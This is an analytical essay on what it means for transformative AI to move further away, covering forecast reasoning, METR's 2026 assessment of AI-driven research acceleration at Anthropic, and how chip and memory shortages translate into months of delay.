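# Which events move the world further from transformative AI, and how to judge their effect on AI risk

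## What it means to move further from transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has built it, and forecasters disagree by decades about when anyone will. When a laboratory delays a model or a government restricts chip exports, some people conclude that transformative AI has moved further away, and often that the world is a little safer as a result. The first judgement is about time and the second is about danger, and one can be right when the other is wrong. Both depend on what "further" means, and people use the word in at least four senses.

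### What would count as transformative

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) roughly defined it as AI that sets off a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test, which AI could pass in several ways. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs or over half of world wages in 2016, at about the cost of employing people. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the transition. Karnofsky acknowledged that even this test left plenty of room for judgement.

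Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a threshold of ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines it in its overview *AGI* as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. The overview includes transformative AI as a related concept that concerns change in society.

Transformative AI and AGI are different, and either could exist without the other. Karnofsky imagined a system that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technology as the industrial revolution did, but lacks many other human abilities. It would be transformative without being AGI. An AGI could also be too expensive to change much. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, raised this possibility against another author's forecast, which estimated when developers would have enough computing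 power to train an AGI. The forecast's threshold for "transformative", however, was world output or energy use at 130% of its previous peak, or fewer than a billion people left alive. Sanders asked how likely it was that training an AGI would cause any of those things. The distinction matters for judging events because a rise in the price of computing might leave the first AGI roughly on schedule but delay cheap, plentiful AGI by years.

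Three years after Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Consultancies and governments had long been announcing that AI was transforming finance or American life, which probably added to the confusion. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) proposed splitting the term into levels. Every level requires practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change a single domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Only "radically transformative" AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is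 the level Karnofsky meant. By contrast, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that existing AI could already be narrowly transformative if enough people deployed it.

### Four meanings of "further"

If an earthquake forced a year-long shutdown of the plants that make most of the world's advanced AI chips, would transformative AI have moved further away?

A disruption to the supply of new chips would probably move the world further from transformative AI, if "further" means a later expected date. Developers would have fewer new chips for training and experiments, so their systems would tend to come later. A year without new chips need not cause a full year's delay, since developers would still have their old ones.

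If moving further from transformative AI means having more work left to do, the earthquake doesn't do that. The same research problems remain unsolved, and training the eventual system still takes as much computation. The remaining work could even shrink if the chip shortage pushes researchers towards algorithms that need fewer chips.

No one has lost a capability either. Trained models are files, and both the files and the data centres that run them still exist. Moving literally backward would take something far worse, such as the destruction of both the stored copies and the people who know how to make new ones.

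A year's closure would barely change the probability that transformative AI ever arrives. That probability would fall noticeably only if the shortage led to something lasting, such as a war from which the chip industry never recovered.

An event can make transformative AI less likely to arrive and still move its expected date earlier. This is because "never" has no date, so the expected date is an average over only the futures in which the technology arrives. Suppose there is a 50% chance of arrival in 2035, a 30% chance of arrival in 2065 and a 20% chance that it never arrives. The average date is about 2046. If an event turns half of the 2065 futures into futures where the technology never arrives, the chance of arrival drops from 80% to 65%, but the average date moves earlier, to about 2042, because it includes fewer late arrivals. A median over all the futures avoids this problem because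 it counts "never" as later than any date. From here on, "distance" means the expected time until arrival, and I use separate names for other senses.

### The baseline

Discussions of whether the world is moving nearer to or further from transformative AI are often confused because time passes whatever happens. Suppose that on 1 March 2026 a forecaster expects transformative AI on 1 March 2036, 120 months away. AI progress in March is slower than she expected, so on 1 April she delays her forecast date to the middle of March 2036. Transformative AI is now about 119½ months away by her forecast, which is nearer than it was on 1 March but half a month further than the 119 months she had expected to remain by now.

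Both statements are true, but they compare the present with different things. The second compares it with what one would have expected had the event not happened, which is the useful comparison for judging an event. This expectation, the baseline, already includes a normal run of setbacks, so a restriction that everyone expected may change nothing on the day it takes effect.

Something like the slow March happened across the whole field in 2025. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, describes how OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, led to a wave of short forecasts for AGI in late 2024 and early 2025, and how opinion swung back in the second half of 2025. AI kept getting a bit more useful every month throughout. Then in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving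 AI. Anyone who concluded from the mood of late 2025 that the technology had gone backwards was mistaking progress that fell short of very high expectations for a reversal.

### Pace and evidence, distance and risk

Individual forecasts also changed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had a median date for an AGI-like threshold of 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 that November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The reasons he listed include corrections to the group's forecasting model and early results from a newer one, neither of which slowed AI research.

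The forecast date of transformative AI can move later for two different reasons. An earthquake can put the world on a slower path than it would otherwise have taken. Correcting a forecasting model leaves the path unchanged but shows that the earlier forecast was wrong. Both might move a forecaster's median by the same two years, so nobody could tell from the median alone which had happened. Some events do both. A failed training run delays the laboratory by some months, and it may also show that the method is harder than people thought. How far such evidence should move a forecast is a separate question.

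The other distinction is between distance and risk, where risk means the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe through loss of control or misuse. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes this distinction in a long list of things that might happen before advanced AGI. It uses separate codes for those that might affect timelines, the technical difficulty of making AI safe, and the difficulty of coordinating policy, and one entry can have several codes.

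Kokotajlo's entry on investment shows why one code is not enough. A rush towards AGI, with major nations starting megaprojects, might bring it sooner, with proportionally less spending on safety. It might also leave less hardware overhang, his term for computing hardware that could be switched to powerful AI as soon as the software exists. A rush *away* from AGI might delay it and give safety a larger share of the money, but leave more hardware idle. Kokotajlo thought that an AGI arriving in such conditions could grow very quickly in capability. A single event therefore gets one entry under distance and two opposing entries under risk. People disagree about whether a later arrival would make anyone safer on balance, and the date alone cannot resolve that disagreement.

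### Which events could do it

Kokotajlo called his list a brainstorm. The items that could delay AGI include stagnation in computing hardware, a general slowing of science, a public or ideological turn against AI, and a global catastrophe such as a nuclear exchange, a pandemic or a solar storm that takes down the electrical grid. He also considered the sudden destruction of a strategically important place, such as a chip plant or a technology hub, and noted that all the hardware relevant to AI research came from a handful of locations. He pointed out that if science slows down, the other events on the list have more time to happen before AGI does. According to the AI Futures Project, his median date for AGI in early 2020 was 2050, which left a good deal of time for these events. A forecaster who now expects AGI within a decade should consider most of them less likely to happen first.

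*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for an Open Philanthropy contest, gives a shorter list of ten things that all had to go right by 2043. It estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. Its threshold is demanding, since AI must be able to do nearly all valuable tasks for no more than a human would cost, which the paper sets at $25 an hour. Sanders also raised the earlier question of whether an expensive AGI would transform anything.

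| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
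| No derailment by pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The last five rows list events that could derail progress. Regulation and war are the most likely to do so, at 30% each. The chances of avoiding each of the five events multiply to 38%. The five technical rows multiply to about 1.1%, and 38% of that is the headline 0.4%. Removing every derailment would therefore raise the forecast to just 1.1%. Derailment here means only that transformative AGI doesn't arrive by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still gave it a 41% chance of arriving by 2100.

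The obvious objection is that almost any ten probabilities multiply to a small number. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy: if you split an outcome into enough steps and give each a modest-sounding probability, the product will be tiny however likely the outcome really is. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection and defended their method at length. The multiplication is valid, because the probability that several things all happen equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, whether or not they are related. The problem is that people choose the wrong probabilities. The estimate for the eighth step should assume that the first seven uncertain steps have already succeeded, but it is very easy to base it on the present world instead.

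The row for war is an example. Much of the case for it concerned Taiwan, on which chip production now depends. On the forum where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders posted the paper, a critic objected that Taiwan would matter far less in a world that had already expanded chip production massively. One of the pair agreed that they had perhaps anchored on today's geography. But their 46% for chips and power did assume a world on course for transformative AGI, and would otherwise have been much lower.

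A second fault, which is harder to repair, is that a chain of required steps ignores how strength in one place can make up for weakness in another. For example, unusually efficient algorithms reduce the need for chips. One commenter illustrated this with the sum of five random quantities. The sum has about a one in two chance of beating its average, but someone who requires each quantity to beat its own average would put the chance at one in thirty-two.

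The chain also includes derailments but no events with the opposite effect. The critic who raised Taiwan proposed adding "rerailments", events as extreme as a war or a depression that would put a lagging world back on schedule: an international race, a key breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, or an investment boom. If each of these three has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 14%. Since the original figures put the chance that the world is off track at 99%, nearly all of that 14% is added to the forecast, which becomes more than thirty times higher. At 1% each, the forecast would still be about 3%. The reply from the paper's side was that including such events was very reasonable and did give much higher numbers. That concession seems to rule out 0.4% as a precise figure. It doesn't invalidate the list of setbacks, but any list made up only of setbacks will be biased towards the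 conclusion that the world is moving further from transformative AI.

In comments after publication, Sanders repeated his 0.4% forecast for 2043. For 2053 he guessed 3% "without much thought", because ten more years would greatly help with building chip plants, gathering training data and recovering from rare setbacks. He also agreed that AGI by 2043 was far more likely than transformative AGI, so Lifland's 2035 contradicts him less than it might appear to.

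Nobody can score the 2043 figure for another seventeen years, but Sanders also made predictions for 2030. He predicted that by then there would be no AI that could do all of his 2023 job at OpenAI, no AI chief executives running their own companies, no self-replicating AIs gathering resources on the internet, and no AI retail workers, swimming instructors or house cleaners. Only the last three depend much on robots, so if he turns out to be wrong, it will matter which predictions he got wrong.

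## News that changes the forecast but not the pace of progress

In November 2026, a report by METR led many people who follow AI to decide that transformative AI was nearer than they had thought. METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. The speed-up had begun about a year earlier. Anthropic's research would have run at the same speed that autumn without the study, but outsiders would have known less about it.

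### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether progress at the company had sped up, how much of the speed-up came from AI, and whether anything would soon stop it. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records on training compute, headcount, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

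The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Drawing also on evidence outside the index, METR judged that progress on well-specified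 tasks was "around twice" the old rate. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried many more. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave the polls very little weight. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

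Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could reveal only that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. Even the full evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

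### Who changed their forecasts

METR's staff were among those who changed their minds. They had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on growth in compute. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, considered it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, taken at face value, it implied much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

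Cotra used the doubling to estimate how much faster AI made researchers. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. Compute was not growing faster than before, so algorithms had to account for the whole speed-up. To double the total, they would have to improve three times as fast if they had supplied half of the old growth, or two and a half times as fast if they had supplied two-thirds. Cotra allowed a range of two to three. Better algorithms need researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess was that AI made them about ten times faster.

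That is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, though a rough model and an emoji vote are not strong evidence. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* had gone through nearly the same steps in the opposite order. It estimated that AI sped up engineering by 1.6 times, and that this sped up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The two estimates are based on mostly the same view of how research works, but they differ on how much AI was helping.

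The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many people had shortened their timelines, but he changed his own only slightly. He had made his major changes earlier, and he argued that anyone who needed a major change now had previously made a mistake. The clues were already public. In July Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, had used Anthropic's published figures on code to argue that AI more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some colleagues disagreed. Anthropic had also announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

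Mowshowitz's criticism is a little harsh on people who had only the public record. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, which METR read, Anthropic added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A forecaster who trusted the public wording had some reason to be surprised in November.

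### How far news should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a "fast" world, where transformative AI arrives soon, and 70% to a "slow" one. She hears that METR is studying Anthropic. She thinks METR will report a large speed-up with 80% probability if the world is fast and 40% if it is slow, since benchmarks can mislead and a company can speed up without reaching transformative AI soon. Out of 1,000 worlds that fit her beliefs:

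| | Fast | Slow | Total | Share that are fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR reports a large speed-up | 240 | 280 | 520 | 46% |
| METR does not | 60 | 420 | 480 | 12.5% |
| All worlds | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |

She should raise her probability of a fast world from 30% to 46% if the report appears, and lower it to 12.5% if it doesn't. The report has a 52% chance of appearing, so the weighted average of the two results (52% of 46% plus 48% of 12.5%) is 30%, the same as her current probability.

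This rule, called conservation of expected evidence, holds for any numbers. If she could predict that the news would raise her forecast on average, she should have raised it already. So if getting some news would move a person's forecast one way, not getting it must move the forecast the other way. Someone who takes METR's finding as proof of a speed-up, but would have taken a finding of no speed-up as proof that Anthropic was hiding one, breaks the rule. His belief in a speed-up would rise whatever METR found, so the assessment can't be his reason for it.

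The report and its absence can move a forecast by different amounts. If a second forecaster starts with an 80% prior for the fast world and the other numbers stay the same, the report raises her forecast by only 9 points, to 89%, but its absence would lower it by 23, to 57%. Mowshowitz's small change makes sense for someone in roughly this position, but he should also have been ready to make a large change in the other direction if METR had found nothing.

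"Absence" here means that METR looked for a large speed-up and did not find one. If METR had never gained access, the lack of a reported speed-up would have been much weaker evidence, because it would have been about as likely whether progress was fast or slow.

The same reasoning explains why METR's report persuaded people whom Anthropic's own claims had not. In early 2026, heavy users of AI at Anthropic reported that it roughly doubled their output. In a forum thread started by wunan, one commenter didn't believe this because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. If staff would be just as likely to report a doubling when it wasn't real, their report shouldn't change anyone's forecast. METR's finding is stronger evidence because outsiders who saw the internal data would be less likely to reach it if progress were slow. The redactions weaken that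 evidence because readers can't check the hidden part for mistakes.

One way to follow the rule is to name the decisive evidence beforehand. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* did this for an earlier Anthropic model. Its author thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees do everything four times faster, but promised to shorten his timelines radically if he came to believe it. If Cotra's calculation is correct, Anthropic is now past that threshold. By the same logic, each earlier month in which the Redwood author looked for such evidence and found none should have lengthened his timelines slightly.

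Whether news should move a forecast earlier or later depends on what the forecaster already expected. In 2025 METR published a study of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and many readers took its rising trend as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study revealed little about AGI beyond counting against the most aggressive forecasts. A reader who already expected AGI within a year or two should have moved that date later, even though the study showed rapid progress.

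### Claims that AI has hit a wall

The same rule applies to disappointing releases. Anyone who would have shortened their timelines after an impressive GPT-5 should have lengthened them after an underwhelming one. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users found it a small step after a long wait, and some commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled. That conclusion required much stronger evidence than one release could give, but people who lengthened their timelines a little were right to do so.

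METR's measurements of "time horizon" soon went the other way. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes. In November Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, then the longest on record. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate a model released in late November would have reached about three and a quarter hours.

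It would be just as hasty to conclude from Opus 4.5 that progress had sped up. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes, which is below GPT-5's central estimate, to over 20 hours. METR said the upper limit was probably noise from limited data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The same test that produced the record could also have been read as a sign that progress had stalled, because at an 80% success rate the model's horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models.

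In 2026 few people could claim that progress had stopped, but many doubted that it was accelerating or expected it to slow soon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early in the year, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they could not keep multiplying it once it made up a sizeable part of their compute.

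Many people saw Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as a leap, but Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* showed that the model's score on a Microsoft test of cybersecurity skills was almost exactly on the existing trend. Mowshowitz doubted that Mythos was a single step up in an otherwise unchanged trend, but accepted that the public models were consistent with that view.

METR's later data count against that view, at least for Anthropic. By October, METR had seen no slowdown at Anthropic and no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It wasn't confident about the bottlenecks because its understanding of them had changed several times during the study. The forum post's prediction could still come true in 2027, and one company's results aren't enough to rule it out for the whole field.

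### One result or a new trend

A single model can't show whether the pace of progress has changed, so a commentator who announces a wall or an acceleration on release day is guessing. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and a new model lands 8 points above that trend. If the models after it also land about 8 points above, the developer made a one-off gain and then returned to the old pace. If they land 12 and then 16 points above, the pace has increased.

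A total can also grow faster when none of its parts does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would grow faster as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company sped up. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, the total grows 4.8-fold when OpenAI earns 80% of the revenue and 6.75-fold when the two earn equal amounts. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep up its growth rate once it earned most of the revenue.

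METR's comparison has a similar weakness. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. METR listed this as one reason its estimate might be too high, along with the index's focus on easily checked tasks. It also had reasons to think the estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

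Later models can help show whether a jump was a one-off or part of a trend, and they often exist before the public knows about them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says Anthropic finished training three models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. All three were unreleased when METR reported. Anthropic had recently published an estimate that progress had sped up 1.7 times, and including the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Including those models also made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump at Mythos.

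The public therefore sees progress after a varying delay. Anthropic's August risk report covered events only up to 15 July. It showed Model 2 scoring 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz suggested that Model 2 might not have been released because it was highly specialised for internal work, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. If developers start to hold models back for longer, public progress will appear to slow even if the frontier advances as fast as ever. A burst of delayed releases would make progress appear to speed up.

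### When the evidence becomes a cause

METR's assessment did not change the pace of progress when it appeared, but it may do so later if people act on it.

Investors had reason to read METR's report because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, in what could become the largest offering ever. In the week of the report, the company warned in its filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic's safety policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, where AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought the company had already crossed that threshold. The filing presents the acceleration as a risk, but investors could also see it as a reason to buy. If the news helps Anthropic raise more money, the company can buy more computing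 power and speed up its research further.

Anthropic was more worried about its rivals. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was studying. The argument is reasonable, though it also suits a company that wants to keep its methods secret. Even the published summary may encourage competitors, since it suggests that using AI for AI research is effective.

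Governments could instead respond to the report by slowing AI development. Mowshowitz urged Congress to demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary. McCandlish said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its progress, along with new safety and security measures. By early November, none of these reactions had gone far enough to show whether the report would speed up AI development or slow it down.

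A forecaster should therefore record what such a report shows about the present pace, and make a second entry if people respond in ways that change that pace. If Congress imposed limits and Anthropic's progress slowed in 2027, the slowdown would not show that METR had mismeasured the pace in October 2026.

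## Shortages, spending cuts and chip controls

Unlike a new measurement, a chip shortage can slow AI research. The length of the delay depends on how much progress came from adding chips and whether developers can make up the loss afterwards.

### From missing chips to months

Developers buy chips to get computing power, so the compute they can use for training depends on how much they spend and how much performance each dollar buys. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold yearly growth, close to the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute that Epoch AI has measured since 2020. Chips also need electricity, and whichever is scarcer limits the computing power available. A data centre with enough chips to use a gigawatt,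 but only half a gigawatt of electricity, can run about half its chips.

Researchers develop better algorithms, which get more out of each chip. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the computation, 100 chips can do what used to take 300. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

Suppose computing power grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold. Because these gains multiply, they are easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Fivefold is 0.70 orders of magnitude, threefold is 0.48, and fifteenfold is 1.18. If computing power stops growing for a year while algorithms keep improving, effective compute ends the year 0.70 orders of magnitude lower than it otherwise would have. The delay is about 7 months, which is how long it takes to gain 0.70 at the normal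 rate of 1.18 a year. A milder shortage, which slows growth in computing power from fivefold to fourfold for a year, causes a delay of about one month.

Epoch AI's estimate was still fivefold in November 2026, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Using either end of that interval changes the delay by only a few weeks. The rate for algorithms is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate 3.5-fold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates ninefold for the models with the best algorithms, with a range of 3 to 40. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match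 an existing model's ability falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Estimate | Delay from a year without compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | The example above | 7.1 months |
| 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues | 6.7 months |
| 9-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 5.1 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low | 4.4 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high | 3.4 months |

The highest figures are probably too high for this purpose, because matching a known result is easier than being first. The ninefold rate is more relevant to the frontier and shortens the delay to about five months, though its range is wide enough to include the original seven months. The examples below keep the threefold rate, so they lean towards longer delays.

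The fivefold rate may not last either. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs can outgrow the chip supply only for a while, by lasting longer or using a larger share of the chips. If growth in training compute also slowed to 2.5-fold a year, losing a year of it would delay progress by about five and a half months. This delay is shorter than at the fivefold rate because chips would have contributed less to progress that year.

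### When algorithms need the missing chips

All these figures assume that algorithms improve just as fast without new chips. They probably wouldn't, since researchers test ideas by training models.

Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate. If A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ and β are positive. More compute for experiments speeds up progress, while β represents how much harder new ideas become to find. After a period of steady growth, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If E stops growing, each further improvement in algorithms takes longer than the one before.

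In this model, the delay from a one-year halt keeps growing after the halt ends. Algorithms continue to improve during the year, so at first the world is less than a year behind. But by then researchers have used up more of the easy ideas than they normally would have with that much compute, so their progress stays slow for a while after the chips return. Compute now follows its old path one year late, and algorithms eventually do the same, so the delay approaches 12 months.

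The model leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added them to it, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, the results barely changed. Halving the growth of compute cut the growth of METR's time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. By the same figures, a year-long hiring freeze would delay progress by one to two months. This estimate counts only human researchers, and METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that AI can now add research labour without any hiring.

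*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a separate reason to expect a longer delay. It attributes 88% of past efficiency gains, measured in orders of magnitude, to changes that help more as training runs get larger, so some of the gain would not appear if training runs stopped growing. If the whole 88% stopped, a one-year halt in growth would cause a delay of more than 11 months. That is an upper limit, because many of these changes would still help somewhat at the present scale.

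### Whether the lost months come back

Suppose the halt happens in 2027, several years before transformative AI would otherwise have arrived. How much the halt delays transformative AI depends on what causes growth in those years.

How fast AI improves may depend on the level already reached. For example, better models may speed up the research that produces the next ones. If so, the halt delays every later advance and speed-up by seven months, however fast progress eventually becomes.

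Growth may instead depend on the date. For example, a wave of new chip plants might open in 2030 regardless of what AI can do by then. If the growth rate has doubled by the time of arrival, from 1.18 to 2.35 orders of magnitude a year, the missing 0.70 orders of magnitude take only 3.6 months to cover, which halves the delay without any effort to catch up. If the growth rate has halved by then, the same loss takes 14 months to cover.

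Both kinds of growth matter. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research suggests growth that depends on the level. Revenue growth also depends on the level, because customers pay for what the models can do. But power stations and chip plants take years to build, so much of the supply over the next few years depends on decisions companies have already made. For a halt in the near future, seven months seems more accurate than 3.6, but a forecaster who expects a large expansion of chip production should choose a figure in between.

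### When compute growth slows for good

A permanent slowdown sets back transformative AI more than a one-year halt because the delay keeps growing. Suppose transformative AI needs four more orders of magnitude of effective compute. At 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, that takes 3.4 years. At half that rate it takes 6.8 years, a delay of 3.4 years. If it needed only two more orders of magnitude, the delay would be 1.7 years.

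Whitfill and colleagues applied this to METR's time horizon. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates. Under their assumptions, halving compute growth would therefore also halve the horizon's growth. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same. Ten times the training compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was similar in both families but levelled off a little for the largest models, and they don't treat this evidence as decisive.

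They then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the old trend, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If returns to compute level off, as the test hinted, the delays are longer, and AI that completes week-long tasks half the time arrives seven years late, compared with two in the main version.

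The delays depend on the paper's explicit assumption that research compute is the bottleneck, so AI can't set off a runaway improvement in software alone. Anthropic's speed-up without faster compute growth is evidence that compute isn't the only thing that matters. Horizons have also grown much faster since 2024 than the seven-month doubling used in the model, so the model's dates are probably too late. The paper's warning about distant milestones would still hold if chips became the main limit again.

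### The memory shortage

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Making one bit of it takes up capacity that could have made about three bits of ordinary memory, according to *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026). Manufacturers gave AI customers priority because those customers would pay more. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, although shipments had risen only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier.

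Buyers of phones and laptops bore much of this shortage. According to a forecast in Dagens' *Rampant AI demand for memory fuels mounting global chip crunch*, high-bandwidth memory would use only 23% of DRAM wafer output in 2026, up from 19%, so AI companies still had many other customers to outbid. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter as in the second. It also sees some signs that growth across all AI chips has slowed further since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation.

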